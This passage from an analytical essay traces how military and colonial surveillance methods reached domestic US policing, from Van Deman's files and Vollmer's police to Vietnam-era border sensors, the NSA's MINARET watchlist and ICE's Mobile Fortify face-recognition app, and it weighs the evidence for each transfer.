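Van Deman retired from the Army the same year and carried on privately. The Army gave him two civilian employees, filing cabinets and working materials, and he built a huge collection of files on the American left, from liberals to communists. After his death the collection was split in two. The Army held the larger part until 1970, then gave it to a Senate subcommittee because it considered the papers too politically sensitive for its own historians to see. Three of Van Deman's associates put the rest in a private library in San Diego, where three governors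 of California had the files searched for information on possible appointees. The state's attorney general seized those files in 1962, saying that unauthorised people had used them for political purposes, but returned them when the library threatened to sue.

These files support McCoy's view that covert surveillance is "remarkably resistant to reform". They are weaker evidence of a boomerang. Van Deman compiled them in the United States, about Americans, more than 25 years after he left the Bureau of Insurgent Records, so only the habit of keeping such files could have come from Manila.

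### August Vollmer's police

Van Deman's agents were soldiers and volunteers who took on police work. August Vollmer, another veteran of the Philippines, made his career in the police. Berkeley elected him town marshal in 1905 and made him its first police chief in 1909. He held that post until 1932, apart from a year in charge of the Los Angeles police.

According to Julian Go's essay in Al Majalla, the Army stuck pins in maps to follow insurgents and find their camps in the plains of Central Luzon, and Vollmer, then a soldier, used this information to hunt them. He later mapped crimes in Berkeley and called it "the art of making war on the map". The phrase shows that Vollmer himself thought of crime mapping as a military technique, but it doesn't mention the Philippines, so it falls just short of testimony that he brought the technique from there. History News Network's *Yes, American Police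 Act Like Occupying Armies. They Literally Studied Their Tactics* adds that Vollmer constantly referred to his service in the Philippines while he was reshaping the police profession.

Go traces Vollmer's mobile patrols to a similar origin. Filipino fighters moved too fast for soldiers advancing in lines, so the Army turned to small mobile units, and Vollmer served in one. As marshal, he put his whole force on bicycles, and in the early 1920s he created a motorised unit in Los Angeles. Before one raid, he told his officers that concentrating force was "supremely important in military science".

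There were other possible sources besides the Philippines. Savannah, Georgia, had mounted police in the 1850s, which Miller traces to the city's slave patrols, and any police chief could have noticed that a man on a bicycle covers more ground than a man on foot. Go says the Army War College inspired Vollmer's training academy, but if so, Vollmer was borrowing from the military and not from the colony. Higate (2025), in a review of *Policing Empires*, complains that Go uses "militarization" as a catch-all. The academy illustrates the problem, because drill, uniforms and academies can make a police force more like an army without bringing home anything the army had used to control a foreign population.

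Go also describes two chiefs of the Philadelphia police. James Robinson, a veteran who took over in 1912, introduced military drill and mounted units. Smedley Butler, who ran the force in the 1920s after serving in the Philippines, Haiti, Nicaragua and elsewhere, set up military-style checkpoints. These practices are good candidates for the personnel route, especially Butler's checkpoints.

The evidence is thinner for the "water cure", an early form of waterboarding that soldiers had used on Filipino prisoners. Government reports in the first decade of the twentieth century revealed that police in some Midwestern cities were using it, but Go cannot name the officers. If veterans did bring it home, that counts against Coyne and Hall's expectation that brutal methods rarely return, though police can hide interrogations from the public about as easily as they can hide files.

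### What Go's argument can establish about cause

In *The Imperial Origins of American Policing* (American Journal of Sociology, 2020), Go calls the adoption of military and colonial methods by domestic police "imperial feedback". He attributes it to perceived racial threat and to veterans who knew the methods.

Careers like Vollmer's can show that police borrowed some methods from the military, but not how common the borrowing was or whether police would have adopted the same methods without it. To answer those questions, researchers have to compare many cities and see whether police forces led by veterans adopted military methods sooner, or adopted more of them, than similar forces led by civilians.

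Even a clear difference between veteran and civilian police chiefs would not prove that military service caused it, because cities did not choose their chiefs at random. Vollmer's supporters in Berkeley said that a man who had fought Filipino guerrillas was the right person to deal with Chinese gangsters, and his first campaigns included raids on Chinese gambling houses. The town's fear of the Chinese may have led to both his appointment and the raids. A civilian chief with the same voters might have raided the same houses, though perhaps he would have talked less about military science.

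The spread of a method between police forces creates the opposite problem. According to Go, pin mapping moved quickly from Berkeley to departments all over the country. Most of them could have learned it from other police, so a city with no veterans might have had pin maps as early as a city with several. A comparison of cities could then find no effect of veterans even if the idea did come from Luzon. Dated records showing when each department first used the method, and where its chief learned it, would help with both problems.

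The role of race is also uncertain. Go (2023), in *Julian Go's "Policing Empires"*, extends the argument back to the beginnings of modern policing and writes that veterans of the Mexican-American War helped to militarise New York's police. Miller accepts that Vollmer brought a colonial element into American policing but thinks New York's 19th-century police reflected domestic ethnic prejudice more than any colonial example. Higate wants more attention to class and capitalism. The Army's record gives him some support, since Van Deman's agents infiltrated a radical union and planned to use mining companies' detectives, and military intelligence under Churchill spied on strikers.

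## Sensors and domestic spying in the Vietnam War era

By 1971 the US Border Patrol was watching parts of the Mexican border with sensors that the military had developed to stop troops and supplies from reaching South Vietnam. In the same years, American police advisers came home from allied countries with ideas about controlling riots, and the Army again compiled files on civilians, as it had under Van Deman. The sensors have the clearest link to the war, the police advisers' ideas a looser one, and the Army's files the weakest.

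### How a passing truck became a target

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through the jungle of Laos. By 1966 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam and took up a law professor's idea of building a barrier across the supply routes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the plan. The Marines started building a fixed barrier near the border between North and South Vietnam, but the military soon gave it up. It kept the part in Laos, known as Igloo White, which was a network of about 20,000 sensors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004).

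Aircraft dropped most of the sensors in strings of five or six, so that at least three in each string would survive. Seismic sensors picked up ground vibrations, and acoustic sensors had microphones. The sensors' radio signals were too weak to reach the analysis centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, so aircraft circled day and night to relay them. Two IBM computers at the centre held maps of the trail and the position of every sensor.

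Analysts could work out a convoy's direction and speed from the order and timing of the signals. For example, if a truck took 80 seconds to travel between two sensors 400 metres apart, it was moving at 5 metres per second and would reach a point 3 kilometres further on in ten minutes. The centre passed the target to air controllers, who normally sent a spotter plane to find the trucks by eye and direct the attack. Strike aircraft could arrive within five minutes. The sensors couldn't fix a truck's exact position, so the aircraft used weapons that covered a whole area.

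Wind, thunder, rain and frogs caused false alarms. The North Vietnamese caused more by driving animals up the trail and hanging buckets of urine in the trees, since one type of sensor detected sweat and urine.

In the system's first few months, from December 1967 to March 1968, the centre nominated 4,665 possible targets, and aircrews confirmed 547 of them, or 12%. Crews never checked about half of the nominations because of bad weather, a shortage of aircraft and more urgent missions. They confirmed about a quarter of those they did check. Some of the rest were real convoys that crews lost sight of in cloud or under the trees.

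Technicians detected trucks more often when they combined two kinds of sensor. When they listened to microphones at random, they detected trucks 6% of the time. In a 1971 trial, they listened only after a nearby device had picked up the ignition of a petrol engine, and the rate rose to 50%.

Nobody could establish how much the system achieved. The Air Force reported destroying or damaging 20,000 trucks on the trail in the 1970–71 dry season. Senate staff said in April 1971 that the Air Force's total for the past year greatly exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75%, although an Air Force historian later found that the claims roughly matched North Vietnam's truck imports. *Cost and Effectiveness of Electronic Sensor and Surveillance Systems*, a report by Congress's auditors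 at the GAO, put the cost of the whole sensor programme at $1.4 billion over four years and concluded that an objective evaluation was not feasible.

### The same sensors on the Mexican border

The government installed intrusion detection systems near the Mexican border in 1970, according to *Sensing Intruders* (Chaar-López, 2019). At the time, federal officials described illegal immigration as a "silent" and "invisible invasion". This fits Coyne and Hall's condition for methods used abroad to be adopted at home, which is that people think the feared group is already inside the country or getting in.

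The best evidence of a transfer is a short passage in the auditors' report. After describing the devices that the Pentagon's sensor office had developed for Vietnam, GAO noted that the Border Patrol had been using them on the Mexican border and was catching more people as a result. GAO did not record whether the Pentagon gave, lent or sold them. The sensors probably came through a government transfer, but this is harder to prove than for the Texas balloons because the sensors lack similar paperwork.

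Other evidence for the link is suggestive. In 1973 the government was building a larger "electronic fence" with buried wires, pressure-sensitive devices and infrared detectors. Brown (2018) reports in *Militarizing the U.S. Border Started with Richard Nixon* that some Border Patrol officers compared it to the "McNamara Line", the popular name for the barrier in Vietnam. This comparison shows that officers saw a resemblance, but it doesn't show where the parts came from. Macknight (2025) goes further in *New Code for the Same Old Dreams*, a profile of Chaar-López, and describes the fence as adapted from the McNamara Line.

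The war was only part of the reason for the Border Patrol's interest in such equipment. Until the late 1950s, its officers relied on binoculars, watchtowers, horses and footprints. They then began to adopt ground sensors, night-vision scopes and low-light television, according to *Electric Eyes*, UC Press' introduction to research by the historian Erica Toffoli. The agency would probably have bought some kind of ground sensor without the war, but Vietnam supplied models that worked and were getting cheaper. The cost of keeping one type of hand-placed seismic detector in the ground fell from about $26 a day in 1968 to $14 in 1970.

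The auditors doubted that ordinary police would have much use for the sensors, which were bulky and expensive. They added that the devices worked best in places where "any personnel or vehicle movement monitored is considered evidence of unfriendly activity". That described a closed supply route in wartime, where almost any truck was a target, but on the border ranchers, cattle, trains and the Border Patrol's own agents also set off the sensors. Even a device that detected movement perfectly would still have raised many false alarms there.

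The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005) says that Border Patrol sensors of the early 1970s produced "numerous false alarms", but gives no rate for that decade. In 1986 officials still hoped for a device that would end the false alarms that "plague current sensor systems", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Gadgets Join 'War' on Mexican Border*.

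By 2005, the inspectors had examined five days of records from three sectors of the south-western border, where each sector received a sensor alert about every 44 seconds. Of 29,710 alerts, 252 led to an arrest, which is less than 1%. Nobody established the cause of 62% of the alerts, often because no agent was free or the agent arrived too late. Among the alerts that agents could explain, about 92% had nothing to do with illegal crossings, 6% came from people whom the Border Patrol detected but didn't catch, and 2% led to arrests.

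The 8% of explained alerts that were real is not directly comparable to the 12% of targets that aircrews confirmed in Laos, because analysts in Thailand had already screened the signals before nominating a target, while every border alert went into the count. The 2005 sensors were also later models. Both places clearly had too few people and aircraft to check the alarms.

The Border Patrol tried to reduce this problem with cameras, much as the Air Force had paired engine detectors with microphones. By 2005 the government had spent over $429 million on the combined system, but the cameras still did not turn automatically towards a sensor that had gone off. At one station, a single employee handled the radio, the sensor alerts and 32 cameras.

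According to Macknight, Chaar-López argues that those in power care little whether border technology works, because its appeal lies in the illusion of clean, automatic control. The Border Patrol's record supports this, since it long kept using sensors that performed poorly and failed to measure whether they saved any labour. But officials also had a practical reason to keep the sensors, because even one with a high rate of false alarms can show where people tend to cross. Sector staff used the data to decide where to post agents.

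### Police advisers abroad and police money at home

Equipment could reach domestic police without the people who had used it in war. People may also have carried techniques home through the Office of Public Safety, part of the US foreign aid agency. From 1962 to 1974, the office trained and equipped police in allied countries, mainly to contain communism. Its longtime director was Byron Engle, a former Kansas City policeman who had helped to reorganise Japan's police during the American occupation. According to History News Network, he introduced US-style uniforms, handcuffs and tear gas there. Schrader writes in *An Empire of Patrolmen* that American police experts advised forces in more than fifty countries during the Cold War.

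Schrader's archival history, *Badges Without Borders*, connects these advisers with policing at home. After the 1967 riots in Detroit, Newark and other cities, President Lyndon Johnson set up the Kerner Commission to investigate. Engle advised it on riot control and recommended the early use of tear gas, which his office had promoted overseas. In 1968 Congress created the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration, which over its lifetime gave state and local governments roughly $8 billion for needs including training, radios, computers and helicopters.

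Engle meets part of the test for the personnel route, since he gave similar advice in both places. But American police had used tear gas since the 1920s, so he can't have introduced it. At most, he encouraged them to use it sooner and more systematically. The advisers had also first taken American police methods abroad, which is one reason Schrader himself objects to the boomerang image.

The Law Enforcement Assistance Administration is harder to count as a case of wartime methods reaching domestic policing. Congress would have had reason to fund the police after several years of riots and rising crime even if nobody had trained police in Saigon. A city's grant for a helicopter is not enough to show a link with counterinsurgency. A researcher would also need an application that cites experience overseas, or an adviser who wrote the specification after coming home.

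In South Vietnam, advisers from the Office of Public Safety helped the police issue identity cards to most adults and file their fingerprints. This was one of the office's most ambitious surveillance projects, but it stayed abroad, and the United States did not adopt a compulsory national identity card.

The office closed after critics accused it of assisting police forces that tortured prisoners. In 1973 and 1974, Congress barred the use of foreign aid money for most police training, but it later added many exceptions. Schrader notes that American police assistance continues today.

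### The Army's files and the NSA's watchlist

In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former captain who had taught at the Army's intelligence school, revealed in the *Washington Monthly* that the Army was watching political activity throughout the United States. Nearly 1,000 plainclothes investigators, working from about 300 offices, reported on protests ranging from Ku Klux Klan rallies to antiwar speeches at Harvard. The Army was preparing to put their reports on a computer. Senate investigators later estimated that the Army had kept files on 100,000 people.

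The Army said it might have to send troops into American cities, as it did in Detroit in 1967, and needed to know what they would face. That explains its maps and lists of local officials, but hardly its files on clergymen and students. Vietnam mattered because many of the protests that agents attended were against the war. But the Army had carried out similar surveillance of opponents of the First World War, so its own history at home is a closer precedent for the files than anything it did in Asia.

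The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, provides a better example of migration. From 1967 it searched international calls and messages for the names of Americans on a watchlist, a project it named MINARET in 1969. The FBI, the CIA, the Secret Service and the federal narcotics bureau supplied names. Lew Allen, the agency's director, testified in 1975 that the lists had held about 1,200 American names, plus 450 on a separate list for drug trafficking. Records declassified much later showed that the people listed included Martin Luther King, Muhammad Ali and Senator Frank Church.

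The director's testimony confirms that the agency, which was built to spy on foreign powers, sent information about Americans to domestic law enforcement agencies. It issued these reports without its usual markings so that readers could not easily tell where they came from. The agency also received telegrams from American cable companies through a secret arrangement that dated from 1945 and closely resembled MI-8's agreement with Western Union a generation earlier.

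### A court case that failed and a law that passed

Pyle's article prompted Senate hearings. The Army promised to destroy most of the files, and in 1971 the Defense Department restricted what it could collect about civilians. The antiwar organiser Arlo Tatum and other activists had meanwhile sued, arguing that the surveillance discouraged people from speaking freely. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. It held that feeling deterred by the existence of a surveillance programme was not enough to bring a case, and that the plaintiffs had to show a specific harm that had happened or was about to happen. The Court did not decide whether the surveillance was lawful.

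Later plaintiffs have had difficulty proving such a harm because people under secret surveillance rarely know enough about it. In 2013 the Supreme Court relied partly on *Laird* when it dismissed a challenge to Section 702, a 2008 law on intercepting foreigners' communications. The decision makes it harder for a court to stop a military method already in use at home, though it does not itself bring such methods into domestic use.

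A week before *Laird*, the Supreme Court had ruled unanimously that the government needed a warrant to wiretap Americans in domestic security cases. It left open what the government could do when the target was a foreign power or its agent. The NSA ended MINARET in 1973 after the Attorney General raised doubts about its legality. Two years later, a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church exposed the watchlist, the telegrams and years of FBI and CIA spying on Americans. The committee's work led to permanent intelligence committees in Congress and to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978.

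The 1978 act filled the gap that the Supreme Court had left. To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government generally has to persuade a judge on a special court that there is probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. It does not have to show probable cause of an ordinary crime, which a police wiretap requires. For citizens and permanent residents, the judge cannot base the finding only on speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. The government could not have met this test for many of the people on the MINARET lists.

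The same act also allowed prosecutors to use evidence from these wiretaps in criminal cases with the Attorney General's approval. For years the Justice Department kept intelligence officers and prosecutors apart, so that nobody would use the lower standard to build ordinary criminal cases. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress kept the requirement to go to a judge but required only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose" of the surveillance, which made sharing much easier.

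### What soldiers may do for the police

An older law, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, limits the military's role more directly. It made it a crime to use the Army to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress had authorised it. White southern Democrats had pushed for the act after federal troops protected Black voters during Reconstruction. Congress extended it to the Air Force in 1956 and to the Navy and Marines in 2021. It does not cover the National Guard under a governor's command, and the Insurrection Act lets a president use troops in some emergencies.

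The act's limits on indirect help were unclear. In 1972 President Richard Nixon ordered the Air Force to install radar in Texas and New Mexico to catch smugglers' planes, according to Brown. During the siege of Wounded Knee in South Dakota the following year, the Army supplied federal agents with equipment and advice. Judges in the criminal trials that followed disagreed about whether this was legal. One concluded that the act forbade soldiers from actively enforcing the law but allowed the military to supply equipment.

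In December 1981, when politicians were demanding more military help against drug smuggling, Congress allowed the armed forces to give police any relevant information they collected in the normal course of training or operations. The military could also lend police equipment, train them to use it and, in drug, customs and immigration cases, supply people to operate it. The law required the Defense Department to issue rules barring soldiers from taking a direct part in searches, seizures and arrests.

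The ban on direct enforcement still applies. In September 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that the Trump administration had broken the Posse Comitatus Act by using troops for police work in Los Angeles, and the government appealed. But the 1981 changes matter more for surveillance, because police can benefit from a military sensor or aerial photograph without a soldier making an arrest. In 1988 Congress went further and told the military to consider the police's need for information, as far as practicable, when planning training and operations.

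## Handheld face and fingerprint scanners, from Iraq and Afghanistan to American streets

After 2001, the US military collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of millions of people in Iraq and Afghanistan, which the 1981 law allowed it to share with police. Some of these records now reach American law enforcement through linked databases. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also has its own handheld scanner, a phone app called Mobile Fortify. The app works much like the scanners soldiers used, but its technology seems to have come from airports.

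### The scanners that soldiers carried

US forces relied mainly on two devices. The Biometrics Automated Toolset, or BATS, was a laptop with a camera, fingerprint reader and iris scanner attached, for use at bases, checkpoints and prisons. The Handheld Interagency Identity Detection Equipment, or HIIDE, had similar sensors but was the size of a large camera, so a patrol could carry it. A full enrolment consisted of scans of both irises, ten fingerprints, a face photograph, and typed details such as the person's name and where the soldiers had met them.

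Patrols were often out of reach of any network, so the HIIDE stored a watchlist in its memory. A soldier scanned an eye or a finger, and the device compared it with the stored records. If it found a match, the screen showed the person's record and the watchlist instruction, such as to detain them or keep them off the base. If there was no match, the soldier could enrol the person.

Back at base, soldiers copied the new records onto a BATS computer and loaded a fresh watchlist. The records then went to the Defense Department's central database in West Virginia, where computers compared them with everything else on file, including fingerprints lifted from bomb parts. A man soldiers had scanned and released could therefore become a bombing suspect days later.

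The GAO reported in 2012 that US forces in Afghanistan had made over 1.6 million biometric enrolments of more than 1.1 million people between 2004 and 2011, and had used them to identify about 3,000 enemy combatants. That is one combatant for roughly every 370 people enrolled. The New York Times reported in 2011 that 2.2 million people had been enrolled in Iraq.

Soldiers enrolled detainees in biometric databases, but also many people who were not suspects, including job applicants, police recruits and ordinary residents. After the battle for Fallujah in November 2004, people who wanted to return home had to give fingerprints and iris scans for an identity card. The authorities put people on file because of the community they belonged to, as the authorities in British India had done under the Criminal Tribes Act.

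The military did not always keep the data safe. In 2022, researchers from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, bought used military scanners on eBay. One still held the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, most from Afghanistan and Iraq.

### How the databases connect

In 2004 the Defense Department set up its central biometric database, the Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS), near the FBI's fingerprint centre in West Virginia. It modelled the database on the FBI's own system and used it in Iraq and Afghanistan. The FBI's paper files had used Edward Henry's classification for decades, a police technique that came from Bengal and reached Washington through London.

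The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees both ICE and the border agency, has a different database with the same full name, which it shortens to IDENT. The immigration service started IDENT in 1994, ten years before the military's system began, to recognise people who repeatedly crossed the Mexican border.

| Database | Main contents | Who can search it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department: ABIS | People whom US forces enrolled abroad, and prints from bombs and weapons | The military directly; the FBI and DHS through electronic links |
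| FBI: Next Generation Identification | Prints and photographs from arrests, and prints from background checks | Federal, state and local police; the military and DHS through links |
| DHS: IDENT | Visa applicants, foreign travellers, and people whom immigration officers have stopped | DHS and the State Department; the FBI and the military through links |

Local police have no direct access to the military's records, but they can reach some of them through the FBI. The links took years to build. In 2011 GAO found that one collection device, used mainly by the Army, didn't meet the Defense Department's own data standards, so the department could not automatically search about 630,000 of its records, or 13%, against the FBI's 94 million.

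In 2011, the FBI arrested Waad Ramadan Alwan, an Iraqi refugee, in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Its examiners had found his fingerprints on part of an unexploded bomb that US forces recovered in Iraq in 2005. Alwan pleaded guilty to terrorism charges. This is a well-documented case of the government using evidence that soldiers collected in an occupied country to prosecute someone in an American court.

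Evidence that the equipment passed from the military to the police is weaker. In 2015 the New York Times reported that dozens of American police departments were adopting face recognition software, which the military had used for years in Iraq and Afghanistan. In San Diego, officers photographed people on the street and searched for them among local booking photographs. They stopped at the start of 2020, when California banned face recognition on cameras that officers carry. The article shows that the military used such software first, but not that San Diego learned of it from the military.

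### From photograph to result

Mobile Fortify became public in mid-2025, when the news site 404 Media obtained internal ICE emails. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) quotes several of them. With later documents, they show how a search works:

1. An officer points a government phone at someone's face, or uses its camera to capture fingerprints without a separate reader.
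2. The app sends the face to two systems run by U.S. Customs and Border Protection. The Traveler Verification Service normally checks people entering and leaving the country. The Seizure and Apprehension Workflow has a gallery of people about whom the agency holds "derogatory information".
3. If the software finds a match, the officer sees the person's name, date of birth, nationality and immigration file number, and whether a judge has ordered their deportation. This list comes from user manuals described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*.
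4. DHS keeps the new photograph for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen. Nobody can opt out, EPIC (2025), a privacy group, noted from an internal DHS assessment.

Reports of the database's size differ in what they count. 404 Media reported a bank of 200 million images, while Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) counted all 1.2 billion face images in the government databases the app draws on. Both figures are counts of images, not people, and frequent travellers and repeat visa applicants have many pictures on file.

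What happens to a photograph afterwards depends largely on the Automated Targeting System, a DHS platform for vetting travellers and cargo. In July 2026 EPIC and three US citizens sued DHS over its surveillance of protesters and observers. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026) describes the platform largely from the department's own privacy documents. An agent can upload a photograph and run a "Super Query" to search by face, as they might otherwise search by name or Social Security number. The new photograph then remains available for the galleries used in later searches. The usual retention period is 15 years, rising to 30 for investigative intelligence and 75 for people who match a watchlist.

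Scanning a stranger therefore also enrols them, even if the search finds no match. The HIIDE could also enrol the people it scanned, but only if the soldier chose to create a record.

### Why a tiny error rate can still produce many false matches

The Traveler Verification Service usually compares a passenger at an airport gate with a small gallery of people booked on the same flight, but the same kind of software has to search a far larger collection when officers use it on the street.

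Suppose a comparison of two different people produces a false match one time in a billion. Someone not in a gallery of 300 people would then get a false match about once in 3.3 million searches. With a gallery of 200 million, the chance would be about 18% per search, by the formula used earlier for the British police database.

Illinois and Chicago allege that ICE had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*. Suppose officers scan 100,000 different people, once each. Assume also that the comparisons are independent, and that the software correctly finds 95% of the people who are in the database and never confuses them with anyone else.

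| Chance of a false match per comparison | Share of scanned people in the database | Correct matches | People with false matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 10% | 9,500 | 16,300 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10% | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 50% | 47,500 | 9,100 | 84% |

In the first row, most matches are wrong even though the software makes only one mistake per billion comparisons. Making the software ten times more accurate helps a great deal, and so does scanning people who are more likely to be in the database (a higher base rate). An officer who photographs random passers-by will get worse results from the same app than one who photographs people at an airport.

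The real figures could be better or worse. The database includes many ordinary travellers, so more than half of the people scanned might be in it. A false match to a tourist's record also does less harm than one to the record of someone a judge has ordered deported. But a photograph taken at an angle on a dark street is harder to match than one taken at an airport gate. The example also assumes a strict match threshold. If the app always returned its closest candidate, everyone missing from the database would get a false match.

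### Known mistakes and scans of citizens

The best-documented mistake happened during an immigration raid in Oregon in late 2025. An officer photographed a woman, known in court as M-J-M-A-, and Mobile Fortify returned a "similar person", but the officer was not sure it was her. A second search returned someone else. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai concluded that only fingerprinting would have made her identity certain, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*.

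Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had called a match from the agency's face-recognition app definitive and had told the committee that an officer could ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated that the person was foreign. But the app can only suggest who someone might be. It does not verify identity, as Wired reported in an article excerpted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*.

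One confirmed failure among more than 100,000 uses does not indicate the error rate, because most people who are falsely matched cannot find out unless they go to court, and an officer who releases them may never find out either.

Scans of citizens are better documented, partly because many of those scanned were filming or following the agents. EPIC alleges that agents in Chicago routinely scanned members of the public. Nicole Cleland of Minnesota, who is suing alongside EPIC, says a Border Patrol agent got out of his car and told her he had "facial recognition". EPIC also alleges that DHS retaliated against observers by cancelling their membership of programmes that speed travellers through airport security.

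In June 2026 the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, acknowledged at a congressional hearing that his department had used face recognition on protesters. It had identified people at protests in Newark, New Jersey, who had also been at protests in Oregon, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*. The administration has repeatedly denied having a database of protesters, but a photograph in the Automated Targeting System can be searched even if nobody has labelled it "protester".

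Agents also used Mobile Fortify during Operation Metro Surge, an immigration campaign in Minnesota in early 2026 that, by the city of Minneapolis's estimate, led to about 4,000 arrests. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that the harm falls disproportionately on Black migrants. The concern is reasonable, because British tests of different software found much higher false-match rates for Black people than for white people, but Mobile Fortify's rates may differ.

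### The app for local police

On 5 June, Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE intended to give local police a similar app, the ICE Task Force Module. The app is for officers whom ICE has authorised to enforce immigration law under the 287(g) programme, named after a section of the immigration statute. One part of the programme, the Task Force Model, allows police to make immigration arrests during routine work.

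A local officer photographs a person, and the app attaches the location. It then searches more than 250 million records, including visa photographs and records from the Traveler Verification Service. The officer gets a text reply with either an instruction not to detain or arrest the person under ICE's authority or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. DHS stores the photograph for 15 years whether or not there was a match. The person gets no privacy notice, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*.

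The text reply is better for privacy because the local officer doesn't immediately see a stranger's immigration file. But if the reply contains no picture, the officer can't compare the two faces and notice an obvious mistake. British police at least require a trained operator to check a match.

Raw Story's *'Recipe for disaster'* counted 1,220 agencies in 32 states and two US territories that could receive the app. NPR reported about 1,300 agencies. Earlier in the year, Biometric Update counted over 1,300 agreements with more than 1,100 agencies, since one agency can sign several. None of these figures shows how many agencies use the app.

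It is also unclear how new the app is. ICE's privacy document gives a launch date of 24 September 2025 but also describes the app as still in development. 404 Media's *DHS Gives Local Cops a Facial Recognition App To Find Immigrants* reports that the border agency put Mobile Identify, an app for the same kind of officer, on Google's app store in November 2025. The two may be the same product under different names.

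Clare Garvie, a lawyer at New York University's Policing Project, told NPR it was unclear whether police would need a reason to stop someone before scanning them. This affects accuracy as well as civil liberties, because if officers can scan anyone they pass, a smaller share of the people they scan may be in the database, and a larger share of the matches would then be wrong.

### Homeland Security's defence and the court cases

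DHS told the Washington Post that Mobile Fortify had "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on access, use and retention, according to Vanderbilt Law School. It told NPR that its methods were constitutional and that it used technology to investigate crime, as other law enforcement agencies do, while respecting civil liberties. ICE's privacy office decided that existing assessments of the border systems would cover the local police app for three years.

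The third of these arguments is the weakest. The assessments cover a system built to check travellers, who expect an official to inspect their documents, not pedestrians in Minneapolis. Biometric Update reported that, after Mobile Fortify went into operation, DHS's own inventory of its AI tools listed an impact assessment, independent review, continuing monitoring and an appeal process as unfinished. The app still had no dedicated privacy impact assessment by June 2026, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026).

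A 2023 directive had been one of the main limits on DHS's use of face recognition. It prohibited the department from using the technology to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or for indiscriminate monitoring. EPIC says DHS rescinded the directive in February 2025, when it disappeared from the department's website.

Several lawsuits bear on the app, but most of them are about more than face recognition:

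- Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026. They argue that the government exceeded its powers by sending the Border Patrol into a state far from the Mexican border. Their complaint also says that DHS's 15-year storage creates a register of people inside the country, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. Judge Sara Ellis heard arguments in September and set 17 November for a ruling on whether to dismiss the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*.
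- In Oregon, Judge Kasubhai issued a preliminary injunction in February 2026. He found that ICE had probably made illegal arrests without a warrant, because officers had not considered whether each person was likely to escape before they could get one. The injunction restricts arrests, not the use of the app.
- EPIC's case relies mainly on the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. The act has an exception for authorised law enforcement, so the result may depend on whether watching ICE agents gave those agents a legitimate reason to keep a record.
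- In Maine, where observers have also sued, court records show how ICE's data on a person can feed border screening, according to Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*.

A Kentucky ruling from November 2026 may matter more for local police. A detective in the town of Florence allegedly arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud based on a face match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. Judge S. Chad Meredith let Osorio's lawsuit proceed and ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused to grant the detective immunity at that stage. If other courts agree, an officer who arrests someone based only on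 the Task Force Module's result could be personally liable. But the ruling does not stop police from scanning people or DHS from storing the pictures.

Some members of Congress have introduced bills to ban or restrict ICE's use of face recognition, and senators including Ed Markey and Ron Wyden have asked the agency to stop using Mobile Fortify.

### Does anything military survive in the app?

With both Mobile Fortify and HIIDE, an officer in the street scans a stranger, searches a government list and can create a permanent record. But Mobile Fortify's known history is in airports and border posts. The Marshall Project's *How AI Surveillance Tech is Creeping From the Southern Border* traces the app to technology for checking people as they enter or leave the country, and the leaked emails name the systems involved.

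The choice of vendor is also evidence that the software did not come from the Army. DHS lists NEC, a Japanese electronics company, as the supplier of the face matching, whereas an American firm, L-1 Identity Solutions, made the HIIDE. NEC was already selling fingerprint systems to American police in the 1980s. Proving that the Army passed this software on would require showing that NEC developed it for soldiers or incorporated code from their devices.

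The Defense Department was already funding face recognition research in the 1990s, through a programme called FERET, and NIST's tests of commercial software grew out of it. FERET was laboratory research, largely on photographs of volunteers. It falls outside the definition of migration because nobody was using the software to control a foreign population.

ICE planned to buy an iris scanner from BI2 Technologies. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* dates ICE's notice of the purchase to August 2025. BI2 had built its business with American sheriffs, which weakens the scanner's link to the military, even though iris scanning was central to the military devices and is still unusual in policing.

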